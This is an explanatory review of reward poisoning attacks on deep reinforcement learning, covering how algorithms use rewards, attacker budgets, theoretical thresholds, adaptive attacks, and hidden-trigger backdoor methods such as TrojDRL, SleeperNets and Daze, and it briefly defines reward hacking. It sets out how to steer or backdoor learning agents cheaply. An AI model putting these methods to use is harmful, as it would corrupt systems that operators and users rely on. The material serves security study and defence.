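# Reward poisoning of deep reinforcement learning: how vulnerable the algorithms are, and whether their differences are real

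## How deep reinforcement learning uses rewards, and what poisoning them means

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward that scores the result, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward. In a reward poisoning attack, someone changes the rewards during training so that the agent learns to behave badly or in a way the attacker has chosen. This can happen wherever rewards come from people the operator cannot vouch for. *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zeng and Singh, 2022) gives the examples of robot controllers and recommendation systems that learn from human feedback, where a user can submit malicious scores.

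In experiments, the same attack often does far more damage to one learning algorithm than to another. The damage also depends on the task, on how large the change is relative to the ordinary rewards, and on how the algorithm uses rewards, so a difference in damage doesn't by itself show that one algorithm is more robust in general.

### States, policies, returns and Q-values

The standard model of an agent's surroundings is the Markov decision process. It has five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function, and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. For a walking robot, the state might be the angles and velocities of its joints, and an action might be the torques its motors apply.

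A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. It can specify a single action or give each action a probability. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network either is the policy or supplies the estimates the policy uses to choose actions, and learning means adjusting the network's weights.

The return is the reward added up over time. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of its Spinning Up tutorial, defines two versions. One is the plain sum over a fixed number of steps. The other covers infinitely many steps and multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and keeps the total finite. With γ = 0.99, a common setting, a reward 69 steps away counts for half its value and a reward 500 steps away for less than 1%. OpenAI notes that people often set up an algorithm to maximise the plain sum but still use a discount factor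 when estimating how good a state is.

Those estimates are called value functions. The Q-function, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following a given policy afterwards. V(s) is the expected return from s when the policy chooses the first action too. The difference, Q(s, a) − V(s), is the advantage of the action: how much better it is than what the policy would do on average. Write Q* for the Q-function of the best possible policy. Anyone who knows Q* can act optimally by taking the action with the highest value in each state, and Q* satisfies the Bellman equation:

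Q*(s, a) = expected value of [ r + γ · max over a′ of Q*(s′, a′) ]

Here s′ is the next state and a′ ranges over the actions available there. An action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best continuation. Many algorithms learn by moving their estimate of the left side slightly towards a sampled version of the right side, and a false reward enters through the r in that sample.

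### The poisoned training loop

In ordinary training, the agent takes action a_t in state s_t at step t, and the environment returns a reward r_t and the next state. Xu and colleagues formalise a set-up in which an attacker sits between the environment and the agent. The attacker observes the state, action and reward, then picks a change Δ_t, so that the agent receives r_t + Δ_t. The attacker alters only the reward, not the states or transitions, and the agent has no copy of the original reward to check against.

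The learner is the agent under attack, together with its learning algorithm. The true reward, r_t, is the number the environment produces, and the poisoned reward, r_t + Δ_t, is the number the learner receives. Studies differ in how much the attacker knows, how large and frequent the changes may be, and what the attacker wants to achieve.

An experimenter has to measure the damage in true reward. This means running the learned policy, adding up the true reward per episode (one run of the task from start to finish), and comparing the total with the clean return, which is the return of a policy trained without attack. The learner's training curve doesn't measure this damage, because it plots poisoned rewards and can rise steadily while the true return collapses. If Δ_t depends only on the current state and action, nothing about the training looks odd, because the learner is training normally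 on a Markov decision process with a different reward function.

Reward poisoning is easy to confuse with three related problems. In a test-time attack on observations, the attacker leaves training alone and alters the inputs to a trained policy to make it act badly. Accidental reward noise is untargeted, so errors that are as often positive as negative tend to average out over many samples, while an attacker places each change where it will affect what is learned. In reward hacking, nobody tampers with anything. The learner finds behaviour that its designers did not want but that scores well under the reward function they wrote.

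### What each family of algorithms does with a reward

DQN, or deep Q-network, is the simplest case. A neural network estimates Q for each of a finite list of actions, and the policy takes the action with the highest estimate, apart from occasional random moves for exploration. The learner stores past transitions in a replay buffer, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and a next state. It draws random batches from the buffer and moves Q(s, a) towards the learning target, r + γ max Q(s′, a′). A poisoned reward therefore corrupts the estimate for s, and the error spreads because that estimate becomes part of the learning target for states that lead to s. Xu and colleagues attacked two descendants of DQN, both of which still learn from r plus a discounted estimate. The dueling version estimates the value of a state separately from the advantages of the actions. The double dueling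 version also uses one network to choose the next action and another to evaluate it.

DDPG, TD3 and SAC extend this scheme to continuous actions such as torques, where an agent cannot list every action and compare the values. CleanRL's *Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG)* describes DDPG as an extension of DQN that keeps the replay buffer and adds a second network, the actor, which outputs an action directly. Training adjusts the actor towards actions that the Q-network rates highly. OpenAI's *Twin Delayed DDPG* explains that DDPG often fails because its Q-network overestimates some values and the actor then exploits the errors. TD3 counters this by training two Q-networks, both on the learning target r + γ · min(Q₁, Q₂), by updating the actor less often, and by adding a little noise to the next action to keep the estimates smooth. SAC keeps the two networks and the minimum, and adds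 a bonus for randomness in the policy. The minimum protects against errors in the networks' own estimates, but it does not apply to r, so a false reward enters the shared target in full and both networks fit it.

SAC has a further point of contact with the reward. In the version that OpenAI's *Soft Actor-Critic* implements, a fixed coefficient sets how much the randomness bonus counts, and that coefficient acts as the inverse of the reward scale. An attack that stretches or shrinks the differences between rewards will therefore also change how random the policy stays. (Practitioners generally prefer a variant that adjusts the coefficient during training.)

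All of these algorithms are off-policy, meaning that they also learn from stored data of earlier policies. The tutorial page *Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient* gives the justification: the optimal Q-function satisfies the Bellman equation for every possible transition, so it does not matter which policy produced the transition. For an attacker this means that one changed reward does repeated work. The default settings in OpenAI's TD3 code make it possible to put a number on that. Training lasts 400,000 steps, the buffer has room for a million transitions, so nothing ever drops out, and the learner draws 100 stored transitions for every step it takes in the environment. The average transition then gets used about 100 times. One from step 4,000 comes up around 460 times, and one from the halfway point around 70 times. (These are expected counts under uniform sampling. They say how often a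 reward gets reused, and not how much harm each use does.)

PPO and TRPO are on-policy, meaning they learn from fresh data collected with the current policy. After each batch of steps, the learner estimates the advantage of each action it took, makes actions with positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, and discards the batch. A false reward is discarded with its batch, but its effect on the weights remains. The usual advantage estimate adds up one-step errors of the form r + γV(s′) − V(s) over the steps that follow, with shrinking weights, so a false reward also alters the credit given to actions shortly before it. It also affects the estimate through V, which the learner fits to the same poisoned rewards. To keep a single batch from moving the policy too far, TRPO explicitly bounds the change, while PPO removes the incentive to push an action's probability beyond a set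 ratio of its old value. Many implementations also rescale the advantages in each batch to mean zero and unit variance, which removes much of any change that affects all steps equally.

Offline methods learn from a fixed data set with no further interaction. Farama Foundation's *medium v0* documents a typical example, a Swimmer data set of a million steps in 1,000 episodes, recorded by a moderately skilled PPO policy. Many offline algorithms use the same kind of learning target as TD3 or SAC and add a way to keep the policy close to actions in the data, because a Q-network's value estimates for untried actions are unreliable and the learner cannot test those actions. Poisoning here means editing the reward column before training starts. The attacker may see the whole data set, and the learner cannot resample a reward that looks wrong.

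### How a change spreads through the values

The effect of reward poisoning depends heavily on which rewards the attacker changes. Suppose the attacker adds the same amount d to every reward in a task that never ends, with γ = 0.99. Every Q-value then rises by d + 0.99d + 0.99²d + … = d/(1 − 0.99) = 100d. Because every action in every state gains the same 100d, the ranking of the actions and the best policy stay the same. The same holds for continuous actions, where the actor follows the slope of Q, because adding a constant doesn't change the slope.

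The smallest example is a never-ending task with one state and two actions. Action A gives a reward of 1.0, and action B gives 0.9.

| Change to the rewards | A pays | B pays | Q*(A) | Q*(B) | Better action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.0 | 0.9 | 100.0 | 99.9 | A |
| −0.2 on every step | 0.8 | 0.7 | 80.0 | 79.9 | A |
| −0.2 on action A only | 0.8 | 0.9 | 89.9 | 90.0 | B |

The selective change reverses the decision even though it moves the value of A by 10, half as much as the harmless uniform change. The attacker has to overcome the gap of 0.1 between the values of the two actions, not the values themselves, which are a thousand times larger.

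Changing the reward at a single step has less effect on the values of states further back. With a discount factor of 0.99, if an attacker adds d to the reward of a step that always comes 69 steps after a given state, that state's value changes by about d/2.

A constant shift in the rewards is guaranteed to be harmless only when the values are exact, though, and a neural network's values are approximate. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a loop of three states with a reward of 3 on one transition and 0 on the other two. With γ = 0.99, the values of the states are about 101, 99 and 100. Each is a common offset of 100, the average reward of 1 divided by 1 − γ, plus a difference of about 1, −1 or 0 that distinguishes the states. An approximation error of 2% of the total is enough to hide these differences. In the paper's experiments on endless tasks, standard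 methods learned much worse after a constant shift in the rewards, while methods that subtract a running average of the rewards were unaffected. These experiments had no attacker, but they suggest that a uniform change could hurt a learner just by making the values harder to fit, without making any bad policy optimal, and that subtracting a running average would remove this kind of harm.

The argument about constants also holds only if the task never ends or every episode has the same length whatever the agent does. If an agent can end the episode by falling over, adding a constant to the reward at each step changes the value of staying upright.

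### Four simulated robots

Much of the evidence on continuous control comes from experiments on a few small simulated robots. They run on the MuJoCo physics engine, and the Farama Foundation now maintains them as part of Gymnasium, a library of test environments. Xu and colleagues attacked DDPG, TD3, SAC and PPO on four of them, Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Swimmer. They attacked the DQN variants, which need a finite list of actions, on four simpler control problems: CartPole, LunarLander, MountainCar and Acrobot.

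Hopper is a torso on a single leg that has to hop forwards in a plane. According to the Farama Foundation's *Hopper* page, its reward at each step is 1 point if it is "healthy" (roughly, not fallen), plus its forward speed in metres per second, minus a small penalty for large torques. Walker2d adds a second leg to the same design, according to the Farama Foundation's *Walker2D* page. HalfCheetah is a flat two-legged runner. The Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah* page lists no health bonus, so its reward is its forward speed minus a noticeably heavier torque penalty. Swimmer is a chain of three links in a viscous fluid, and the Farama Foundation's *Swimmer* page lists the same two reward terms as for HalfCheetah, but with almost no torque penalty. All four stop after 1,000 steps by default.

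| Task | Action dimensions | Reward per step (a is the vector of torques) | Ends early when |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper | 3 | 1 if healthy + forward speed − 0.001‖a‖² | torso is no higher than 0.7 m, leans by 0.2 radians or more, or another state variable reaches ±100 |
| Walker2d | 6 | 1 if healthy + forward speed − 0.001‖a‖² | torso height leaves the range 0.8–2.0 m, leans by more than 1 radian, or a state variable is no longer finite |
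| HalfCheetah | 6 | forward speed − 0.1‖a‖² | never |
| Swimmer | 2 | forward speed − 0.0001‖a‖² | never |

Each torque lies between −1 and 1, so the penalty for effort can reach 0.6 per step in HalfCheetah but only 0.003 in Hopper. The health bonus is much larger. A hopper that just stays upright for the whole episode collects 1,000 points from the bonus alone, and the Farama Foundation lists a reward threshold of 3,800 for the task. A cheetah that stands still collects nothing, and one that runs backwards has a negative return.

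Falling over and running out of time should affect the learning target differently. The experimenter sets the time limit for convenience, so a careful implementation still adds the γQ term at step 1,000, as if the robot had carried on. After a fall there are no future rewards, so the target is just the last reward. For a hopper that earns a steady 3.8 points per step, with γ = 0.99, a fall loses about 380 points of discounted future reward.

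These figures describe version 5 of the tasks, and most of the poisoning literature is older than that. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* dates the tasks to 2016 and the robot models to around 2012, and says the models are unrealistic compared with actual robots. Version 5 fixed two problems that affect the tasks here. Hopper and Walker2d used to receive the health bonus even on an unhealthy step, which under the default settings added one point per fall. Walker2d's right foot also had less friction than its left (0.9 against 1.9), and the two now match. Xu and colleagues cite the original Gym release, so their walker probably had the mismatched feet, and its returns are not strictly comparable with returns on the current version.

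## Attack models: what the attacker knows, may change and wants

An attack model consists of the assumptions a study makes about the attacker. An attacker who can read the learner's value estimates and rewrite any reward has a much easier job than one who sees only the agent's behaviour and can shift one reward in a hundred. Damage figures from two studies are therefore hard to compare unless their attack models match.

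### Knowledge and access

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the environment (its transition probabilities and true rewards), the learning algorithm, or both. In a black-box attack, the attacker starts out knowing neither. Anyone can download and study the Hopper environment, but the settings of somebody else's learner are harder to get, and its current weights are harder still.

An online attacker changes each reward as it arrives, without knowing what the agent will do next. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, consider offline poisoning easier because the attacker has all the data at once. Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024), in *SleeperNets*, describe an intermediate case, the outer-loop attack, in which the attacker waits for an episode to finish and edits the record before the learner trains on it. The attacker can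 then see what followed each action, but must control the training process.

The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks by whether the attacker perturbs states, actions, rewards or the model. Some attacks fall into more than one category because they alter both what the agent sees and its rewards.

### Budgets

The per-step budget B is the largest change the attacker may make to a single reward. The step budget C is the number of training steps whose reward the attacker may change, usually given as a share of all T steps. The episode budget E caps the total change within one episode. The total cost is the sum of the sizes of all changes made during training.

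Suppose TD3 trains on Hopper for 400,000 steps and earns about 3.8 points per step. With B = 10 and C = 1%, the attacker can change 4,000 rewards by up to 10 points each, for a total change of at most 40,000 points. Adding E = 100 would limit the attacker to ten full-sized changes per episode. Spread evenly over training, the same total change comes to 0.1 points per step, less than 3% of the average reward. These attacks are very different, and readers can't tell which one a study tested if it reports only one of the four numbers.

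The phrase "attack cost" is also ambiguous. Zhang and colleagues use it to mean the number of steps at which the learner does not yet hold the target policy, however large the changes are. *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) adds the size of each change to a fixed penalty for every step at which the learner departs from the target policy, and averages over all steps.

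### Goals, and the situations behind them

An untargeted attacker wants only to lower the agent's true return, while a targeted attacker wants to make the agent learn a particular policy, or particular actions in a few chosen states. In a hidden-trigger attack, also known as a backdoor or Trojan attack, the agent behaves normally until a specific signal appears in its input, and then takes the action the attacker chose.

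Zhang and colleagues consider systems that take their rewards from users, such as recommenders that learn from clicks, purchases and viewing time, or chatbots that learn from the mood of a reply. A user who answers a chatbot's compliment angrily turns a good reward into a bad one. Such a user acts online and controls only their own interactions, so a small step budget C fits fairly well. Rakhsha and colleagues describe a seller who posts fake purchases and reviews to raise a product's ranking in an online shop. The seller knows little about the market or the ranking algorithm, so the attack is black-box with respect to both.

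Hidden-trigger attacks usually assume more access. Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019), in *TrojDRL*, consider two attackers. The stronger is a company that trains agents for clients and can alter states, actions and rewards, while the weaker supplies a tampered environment and can alter only states and rewards. Even the weaker attacker may have more access than the developer of an untrusted simulator would. Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, point out that simulators such as MuJoCo receive actions and return states, while code outside the simulator computes the rewards. In that arrangement, a malicious simulator developer can't poison rewards directly.

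These papers offer little evidence of such attacks outside experiments. Zhang and colleagues cite the chatbot Tay, which a group of Twitter users taught to make misogynistic and racist remarks shortly after its release. The episode shows that users will corrupt a system that learns from them, but Zhang and colleagues don't show that the corruption went through a reward signal. Rathbun, Amato and Oprea argue that outsiders can gain control of a training server, citing the 5,175 data breaches counted in a 2024 Verizon report. That count makes the required access plausible, but it doesn't measure how often, if ever, an intruder has altered an agent's rewards.

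### How large a change has to be

Zhang and colleagues proved that for finite tasks, some per-step budgets are too small for any attack to succeed. Their attacker knows the environment and the algorithm, reads the learner's Q-values at every step, and may change each reward by up to the budget B. The learner uses tabular Q-learning, which stores one Q-value for each state and action, without a neural network. It picks a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest Q-value.

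The proofs assume finitely many states and actions, a single best policy, and a task in which random behaviour reaches every state and action again and again. They also assume learning rates that shrink in the standard way, so that their sum is infinite and the sum of their squares is finite.

The argument compares the attacked learner with two imaginary copies that go through exactly the same states and actions. One copy always receives the true reward plus B and the other the true reward minus B. As with the constant shift described earlier, their values settle at Q* + B/(1 − γ) and Q* − B/(1 − γ). No single change exceeds B, so the attacked learner's values always stay between those of the copies. After enough steps, therefore:

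Q*(s, a) − B/(1 − γ) ≤ Q(s, a) ≤ Q*(s, a) + B/(1 − γ)

Suppose the best action in some state leads the next best by a gap g in Q*. The attacker can lower the best action's value by at most B/(1 − γ) and raise the next best's by the same amount, so their order can't reverse if B is less than (1 − γ)g/2. Applying this to the smallest gap in any state gives a budget below which the learner is safe. Zhang and colleagues define four thresholds in all, written Δ₁ to Δ₄. The table calls them B₁ to B₄, since they are values of B, and gives their values on a chain of five states with γ = 0.9.

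| Threshold | Definition | Value on the chain | Consequence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B₁ | (1 − γ)/2 times the smallest gap, over all states, between the best action and the next best | 0.0069 | Below B₁, the learner ends up with the best policy |
| B₂ | (1 − γ)/2 times the largest gap, over all states, between the best action and the best action the attacker accepts | 0.0069 | Below B₂, the attacker can't keep the target policy in place, though the learner may not settle on the best policy |
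| B₃ | (1 + γ)/2 times the same gap as in B₂ | 0.132 | Above B₃, a fixed attack installs the target policy |
| B₄ | no formula; found by simulation | 1 | Above B₄, the guarantee for the fast adaptive attack holds |

Zhang and colleagues prove the result for B₃ by constructing an attack. They raise the Q*-values of the target actions by B/(1 + γ), lower those of the other actions in the same states by the same amount, and use the Bellman equation to compute the rewards that would produce these values. These rewards differ from the true ones by at most B, and a learner trained on them learns the target policy.

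The thresholds leave a wide range of budgets undecided. B₃ is (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) times B₂, which is a factor of 19 for γ = 0.9 and 199 for γ = 0.99. In the earlier example of a never-ending task with two actions that give rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, with γ = 0.99, the theory guarantees that the attack fails below a budget of 0.0005 and can succeed above 0.0995. An attacker who fixes the changes in advance needs just over 0.05, enough to lower the better action's reward below 0.95 and raise the worse one's above it. Zhang and colleagues also found the thresholds loose on the chain, where their attacks already worked at B = 0.1.

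The thresholds depend on the task, the discount factor and the target policy. Multiplying every reward by ten also multiplies every gap, and so B₁, B₂ and B₃, by ten. Because larger gaps raise the thresholds, Zhang and colleagues suggest designing rewards so that good and bad actions lie far apart. The learning algorithm is the same throughout, so the results can't show which algorithms are more vulnerable.

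### Why adapting to the learner can save so much time

A fixed attack bases each change only on the state, the action and the next state. An adaptive attack also uses the learner's current Q-values. This difference hardly affects whether the target policy is reachable in the long run when B is large, but it can greatly affect how long the attack takes.

In the chain, each move gives a reward of −0.1 and reaching the goal at the right-hand end gives a reward of 1, so the best policy is always to move right. The attacker wants the agent to keep moving right everywhere except in the left-most state, where it should move left into the wall. To teach it this, the attacker needs the agent to visit the left-most state, but both the best policy and the target policy move right from every other state. A fixed attacker therefore has to wait for random exploration to take the agent there. With ε = 0.1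 and two actions, an agent whose policy is to move right moves left only 5% of the time. By Zhang and colleagues' formula, the expected wait grows by a factor of about 0.95/0.05 = 19 with each state added to the chain.

Their adaptive attack lures the agent there instead:

1. The attacker ranks the target states by distance from the start and begins with the farthest.
2. Whenever the agent acts, the attacker changes the reward just enough to make moves towards that state look best.
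3. Once the agent arrives, the attacker uses the same method to teach the target action.
4. The attacker moves on to the next target state and leaves the lessons already taught in place.

The order matters because if the attacker first taught "move right" in the second state from the left, the agent would then go from there to the left-most state only by a random move.

The number of steps before the target policy is in place for good is, on average, at most

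k · |S||A|H/(1 − ε) + |A|/(1 − ε) · (|A|/ε)^k · D

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, k is the number of target states and H is the maximum length of an episode. D is the expected travel time between the two states that are hardest to connect, for an agent that takes the best route but still explores at rate ε. The bound requires a B so large that it never restricts the attack. It's also exponential in k: with two actions and ε = 0.1, each further target state multiplies the second term by 20. Zhang and colleagues get a polynomial number of steps for grid worlds in which H grows no faster than |S| and k no faster than the logarithm of |S|.

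Zhang and colleagues prove an exponential upper bound on the number of steps their own fixed attack needs, and they show that exploration takes exponentially long on the chain. They don't prove that fixed attacks need exponentially many steps on every task. In a task where the agent visits every state often anyway, an attacker would gain little by luring it.

The simulations do show a large difference on the chain. Over 100,000 steps, the constructed fixed attack with B = 0.2 left the learner without the target policy for 9,430 steps on average. The adaptive attack with B = 1 needed 30.4, and a version that Zhang and colleagues refined with TD3 needed 13. Some of this comes from the larger budget, but even at B = 1 the best fixed attack they found remained slow. At B = 0.1 the adaptive attacks lost their advantage altogether. On chains of 3 to 12 states with B = 2, the waiting time grew roughly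 exponentially for the best fixed attack and linearly for the adaptive ones. (These runs used a constant learning rate of 0.9, which breaks the condition in the proofs, though on a chain with no randomness in its transitions this probably matters little.)

Zhang and colleagues also tried the approach on a neural network agent, a DQN that had already learned to balance the pole in CartPole. CartPole gives a reward of 1 per step until the pole falls. Their baseline attack subtracted 1.1 from every reward, so each step earned -0.1 and the best policy was to drop the pole early. An adaptive attack trained with TD3 ruined the agent much faster. To keep the attacker's problem manageable, they froze every layer of the network except the last, so they did not test the attack on an agent that trains its whole network.

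### Attacking unknown learners in an unknown environment

Few real attackers can see a learner's Q-values. Rakhsha and colleagues ask how much an attacker loses by starting with no knowledge of the rewards, the transitions or the learning algorithm. In their setting, many learners take turns in the same environment, each for T steps, and the attacker sees their states, actions and true rewards. The attacker must still know the possible states and actions, the discount factor, the starting-state distribution and a bound on the noise in the rewards.

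The main assumption is that each learner is a no-regret learner, meaning that its average shortfall against the best policy shrinks to zero as training goes on. This helps an attacker who leaves the rewards of the target actions alone and lowers the rewards of all others until the target policy is best by a clear margin. Such a learner soon takes the other actions only rarely, so the attacker has little left to change. If a learner takes √T non-target actions in T steps, for instance, it takes 1,000 in the first million steps and 10,000 in the first hundred million, so the share of rewards the attacker must alter falls from 0.1% to 0.01%.

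An attacker who knows the environment can calculate the smallest reward reduction that works. For each action outside the target policy, this is the action's advantage under that policy plus a safety margin, or zero if the sum is negative. An attacker without this knowledge has to explore first, and Rakhsha and colleagues' U2 attack makes the learners do the exploring. It replaces every reward with 0 or 1, chosen with equal probability. All actions are then equally good, but a learner has to try them to detect this. The no-regret assumption rules out neglecting any action, because a learner that did so would fail in a nearly identical task where that action had a slightly higher reward.

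After each learner, the attacker works out which environments are consistent with the observations so far. Once this set is narrow enough, the attacker picks reductions that work in all of them and applies them to every remaining learner. The number of learners used for exploration grows only with the logarithm of the total, so with enough learners and enough steps the average cost goes to zero, as it does for the attacker who knew the environment from the start.

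The result is theoretical, and the main paper reports no experiments. It assumes that every policy visits every state with positive probability, and that the learners are accurate enough to find near-optimal policies within their T steps. The algorithms that Rakhsha and colleagues list as meeting the no-regret assumption are for finite tasks, and deep learners such as PPO and TD3 have no such guarantee. U2 also has no per-step budget, and the operators of the first learners would probably notice that their agents had learned nothing. Attacks built for deep learners lack U2's guarantees and are evaluated by experiment instead.

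### Hidden triggers

Comparing a poisoned agent's return with the clean return can fail to reveal an attack that uses a hidden trigger. In Kiourti and colleagues' attack on Atari games, the trigger is a patch of 3 × 3 pixels in the top left corner of the screen. The attacker adds the patch to a few training frames and sets the reward to +1 if the agent takes the target action and −1 if it takes any other. The negative rewards are needed because the learner uses advantages to update its policy. If the rewards in patched frames were always high, the learner would assign a high value to the frames themselves, and the target action would have little advantage over the others.

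Kiourti and colleagues tested this on an actor-critic learner (an on-policy method related to PPO) in six games. In the targeted version, they altered as few as 20,000 of 80 million training states, or 0.025%. With the patch on screen, the poisoned agents took the target action 99–100% of the time. In Breakout, they lost a life after about 25 frames, roughly the time between two hits of the ball, while a normally trained agent shown the same patch lasted 723 frames. Without the patch, the poisoned agents lasted 621 to 660 frames and the normal agent 613, so checking only ordinary play would not have revealed the poisoning.

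Fixed rewards of +1 and −1 don't work in every task. Rathbun, Amato and Oprea construct a small task in which the later rewards for another action outweigh any fixed bonus, and another in which the bonus leads the agent to take a slower route because it meets the trigger there. Their own attack, SleeperNets, uses the outer-loop arrangement to correct both problems. At a step with the trigger, the attacker gives +c or −c for the action and subtracts the estimated value of what follows, so that only the choice of action counts. The attacker also corrects the reward of the step before, so that the agent neither gains nor loses by meeting the trigger. If the trigger never occurs naturally, an optimal policy in the altered task takes the target action whenever the trigger appears and remains optimal in the original task.

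Rathbun, Amato and Oprea tested SleeperNets on PPO in two Atari games, two driving simulators, a robot car task and a simulated Bitcoin market. In all three training runs of each task, the agents took the target action every time the trigger appeared, and their average return without the trigger was at least 96.5% of normal. A version of TrojDRL that couldn't override the agent's actions succeeded between 57% and 99.8% of the time. Because the attackers stopped altering data whenever the trigger already worked perfectly, SleeperNets needed to alter as little as 0.001% of the training steps in Breakout and 0.0006% in the trading task. Those two percentages describe C, but SleeperNets has no limit on B. The researchers acknowledge that its changes can grow arbitrarily large, so an operator who looks for outliers might detect it.

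More recent work varies the trigger, the rewards and the data. *UNIDOOR* (2025) alters states, actions and rewards together, with a reward that depends on how far the agent's action lies from the target. *TooBadRL* (2025) gives a high reward for any action close enough to the target. This can be the highest reward seen early in training, which keeps the altered reward within the normal range. *CS-GBA* (2026) applies the idea to offline data sets by adding triggers to selected samples and relabelling them with high rewards. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) describes triggers that an attacker can print on paper and reports tests on a real TurtleBot3 robot.

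In Daze, an attack by Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, a malicious simulator occasionally shows the trigger but leaves the learner's reward function unaltered. If the agent responds with anything other than the target action, the simulator ignores its commands for several steps and executes random actions instead, which lowers the agent's reward. They compared Daze with versions of TrojDRL and SleeperNets that they adapted to continuous actions. The learner was PPO, and each attack showed the trigger on 1% of steps. An attack succeeded if every torque came within 0.2 of the target value.

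| Attack | HalfCheetah: success | HalfCheetah: return without trigger | Hopper: success | Hopper: return without trigger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 1,736 | – | 2,085 |
| Daze | 92.4% | 1,628 | 94.1% | 2,322 |
| TrojDRL, adapted | 20.3% | 604 | 25.6% | 985 |
| SleeperNets, adapted | 3.3% | 1,511 | 7.5% | 1,932 |

Daze planted the target action that the reward-based attack aimed for, also in PPO and on the same simulated robot tasks, so the last two rows don't show that PPO or the robots prevent triggers in general. Rathbun, Lin and colleagues suggest that reward poisoning may need a better extension to continuous actions than theirs, which was a penalty proportional to the distance from the target action. The adapted TrojDRL also cut the cheetah's ordinary return by about two thirds, so it failed as a hidden trigger but did the kind of damage an untargeted attacker would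 want.

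## The view that any algorithm that learns well can be poisoned cheaply

Attacks on deep learners lack U2's guarantees, but many of them also exploit the fact that a competent learner soon settles on whatever policy its rewards favour. Xu and colleagues use this fact in an argument that would apply to every algorithm that learns well. Suppose the attacker uses the same false reward function throughout training. The learner faces an ordinary, consistent task, and if it learns well, it finds the best policy for that task. The attacker has chosen the false rewards so that this policy does badly in the real task. As with U2, if the attacker changes only the rewards of actions outside that policy, the learner soon stops trying those actions, and the attacker has almost no more rewards to change.

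The idea is older than deep reinforcement learning. Researchers first developed it for bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among a few actions, with no states to track. Liu and Lai (2021), in *Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning*, credit earlier work with showing that an attacker can steer bandit algorithms with total tampering that grows only logarithmically with the number of steps, so going from a thousand steps to a million doubles it.

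In tasks with states, the cost depends on the learner's regret, which is its total shortfall against the best policy. Suppose that in the false task every non-target action is worse than the target action by at least g. A learner whose regret after T steps is R(T) can then have taken non-target actions at most R(T)/g times on average. Each of them costs the attacker at most B, so:

total cost ≤ B · R(T)/g

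A better learner has a smaller R(T), so an attacker has to change less to poison it. *Provably Efficient Action-Manipulation Attack Against Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proves a bound of this kind for an attacker who replaces the agent's actions but leaves the reward function unchanged. The number of steps the attacker has to alter is at most the regret divided by the smallest gap, plus a term that grows with the square root of the regret.

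### Two actions worth 1 and 0.5

The smallest example has one state and two actions, which give rewards of 1 and 0.5. The attacker wants the learner to settle on the second action. Suppose training lasts 100,000 steps, and the learner takes whichever action looks better on 99% of them and the other action on the remaining 1%.

| Attack | First action pays | Second action pays | Action learned | Steps changed | Total cost |
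| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subtract 2 whenever the learner takes the first action | −1 | 0.5 | Second | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Flip the sign of every reward | −1 | −0.5 | Second | 100,000 | 101,000 |
| Subtract 2 at random on 1% of steps | 0.98 on average | 0.48 on average | First | 1,000 | 2,000 |

The selective penalty and the sign flip teach the learner the same behavior, but the flip needs about 50 times the budget because it has to turn 0.5 into −0.5 every time the learner does what the attacker wants. The random attack has the same budget as the selective penalty but achieves nothing, because it lowers the rewards for both actions equally.

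The damage in the example is limited, because the second action still earns the learner half the best possible reward. How much a real agent loses depends on how bad a policy the attacker can make attractive to it.

### Three attacks and their costs

Xu and colleagues can't rely on regret bounds, because the deep learners in common use don't have them. They assume instead that an efficient learner comes with three small numbers, δ, ε and p. If it trains for T steps in any fixed environment, then with probability at least 1 − p:

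- its best policy has an expected return within ε of the highest possible, and
- the actions it takes during training are, on average, within a distance δ of the best policy's actions.

For a finite set of actions, the distance d is 0 if two actions are the same and 1 if they differ, so δ is the share of steps on which the learner doesn't take the best action. For continuous actions, d is the straight-line distance between the two actions divided by the largest possible distance.

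The simplest of their three attacks, uniform random, serves as a baseline. At each step, with probability κ, the attacker adds a fixed amount Δ, positive or negative. This changes the average reward per step by κΔ, so a policy whose episodes last L steps gains κΔL per episode on average. If all policies have episodes of the same length, as in HalfCheetah and Swimmer, their ranking can't change. The attack also can't worsen the ranking if better policies last longer and the attacker adds reward, or if better policies finish sooner and the attacker subtracts it. In Hopper, the attacker would have to subtract enough that falling over early gave a higher total reward. If the attacker subtracts Xu and colleagues' full per-step budget for that task, 25, on 1% of steps, the average loss is 0.25 per step, which hardly matters when the robot earns about 3.5 per step.

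The other two attacks use a target policy π†, which the attacker generates at random before training, and a radius r:

- Action evasion: Δ_t = −Δ if d(a_t, π†(s_t)) < r, and 0 otherwise.
- Action inducing: Δ_t = −Δ if d(a_t, π†(s_t)) ≥ r, and 0 otherwise.

Here Δ is positive, so both are penalties. The sign in the printed definition of action inducing would make it a bonus, but the surrounding text and the proof both describe a penalty. Neither attack requires knowledge of the true reward function or the learning algorithm. The attacker only has to store π† and compare two actions at each step.

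Action evasion bans one action, or one region of actions, in every state. Xu and colleagues illustrate it with a maze where, at some crossroads, only one direction leads out. If the attacker bans a random direction at every location, the ban will probably block the correct one at some crossroads, and the agent never gets out. In a maze without inner walls, the same ban only causes a detour. Action inducing works in that case because it penalises every action except those chosen by a random policy, so the agent wanders. With only two actions, as in CartPole, the two attacks are equivalent, because banning one action leaves only the other.

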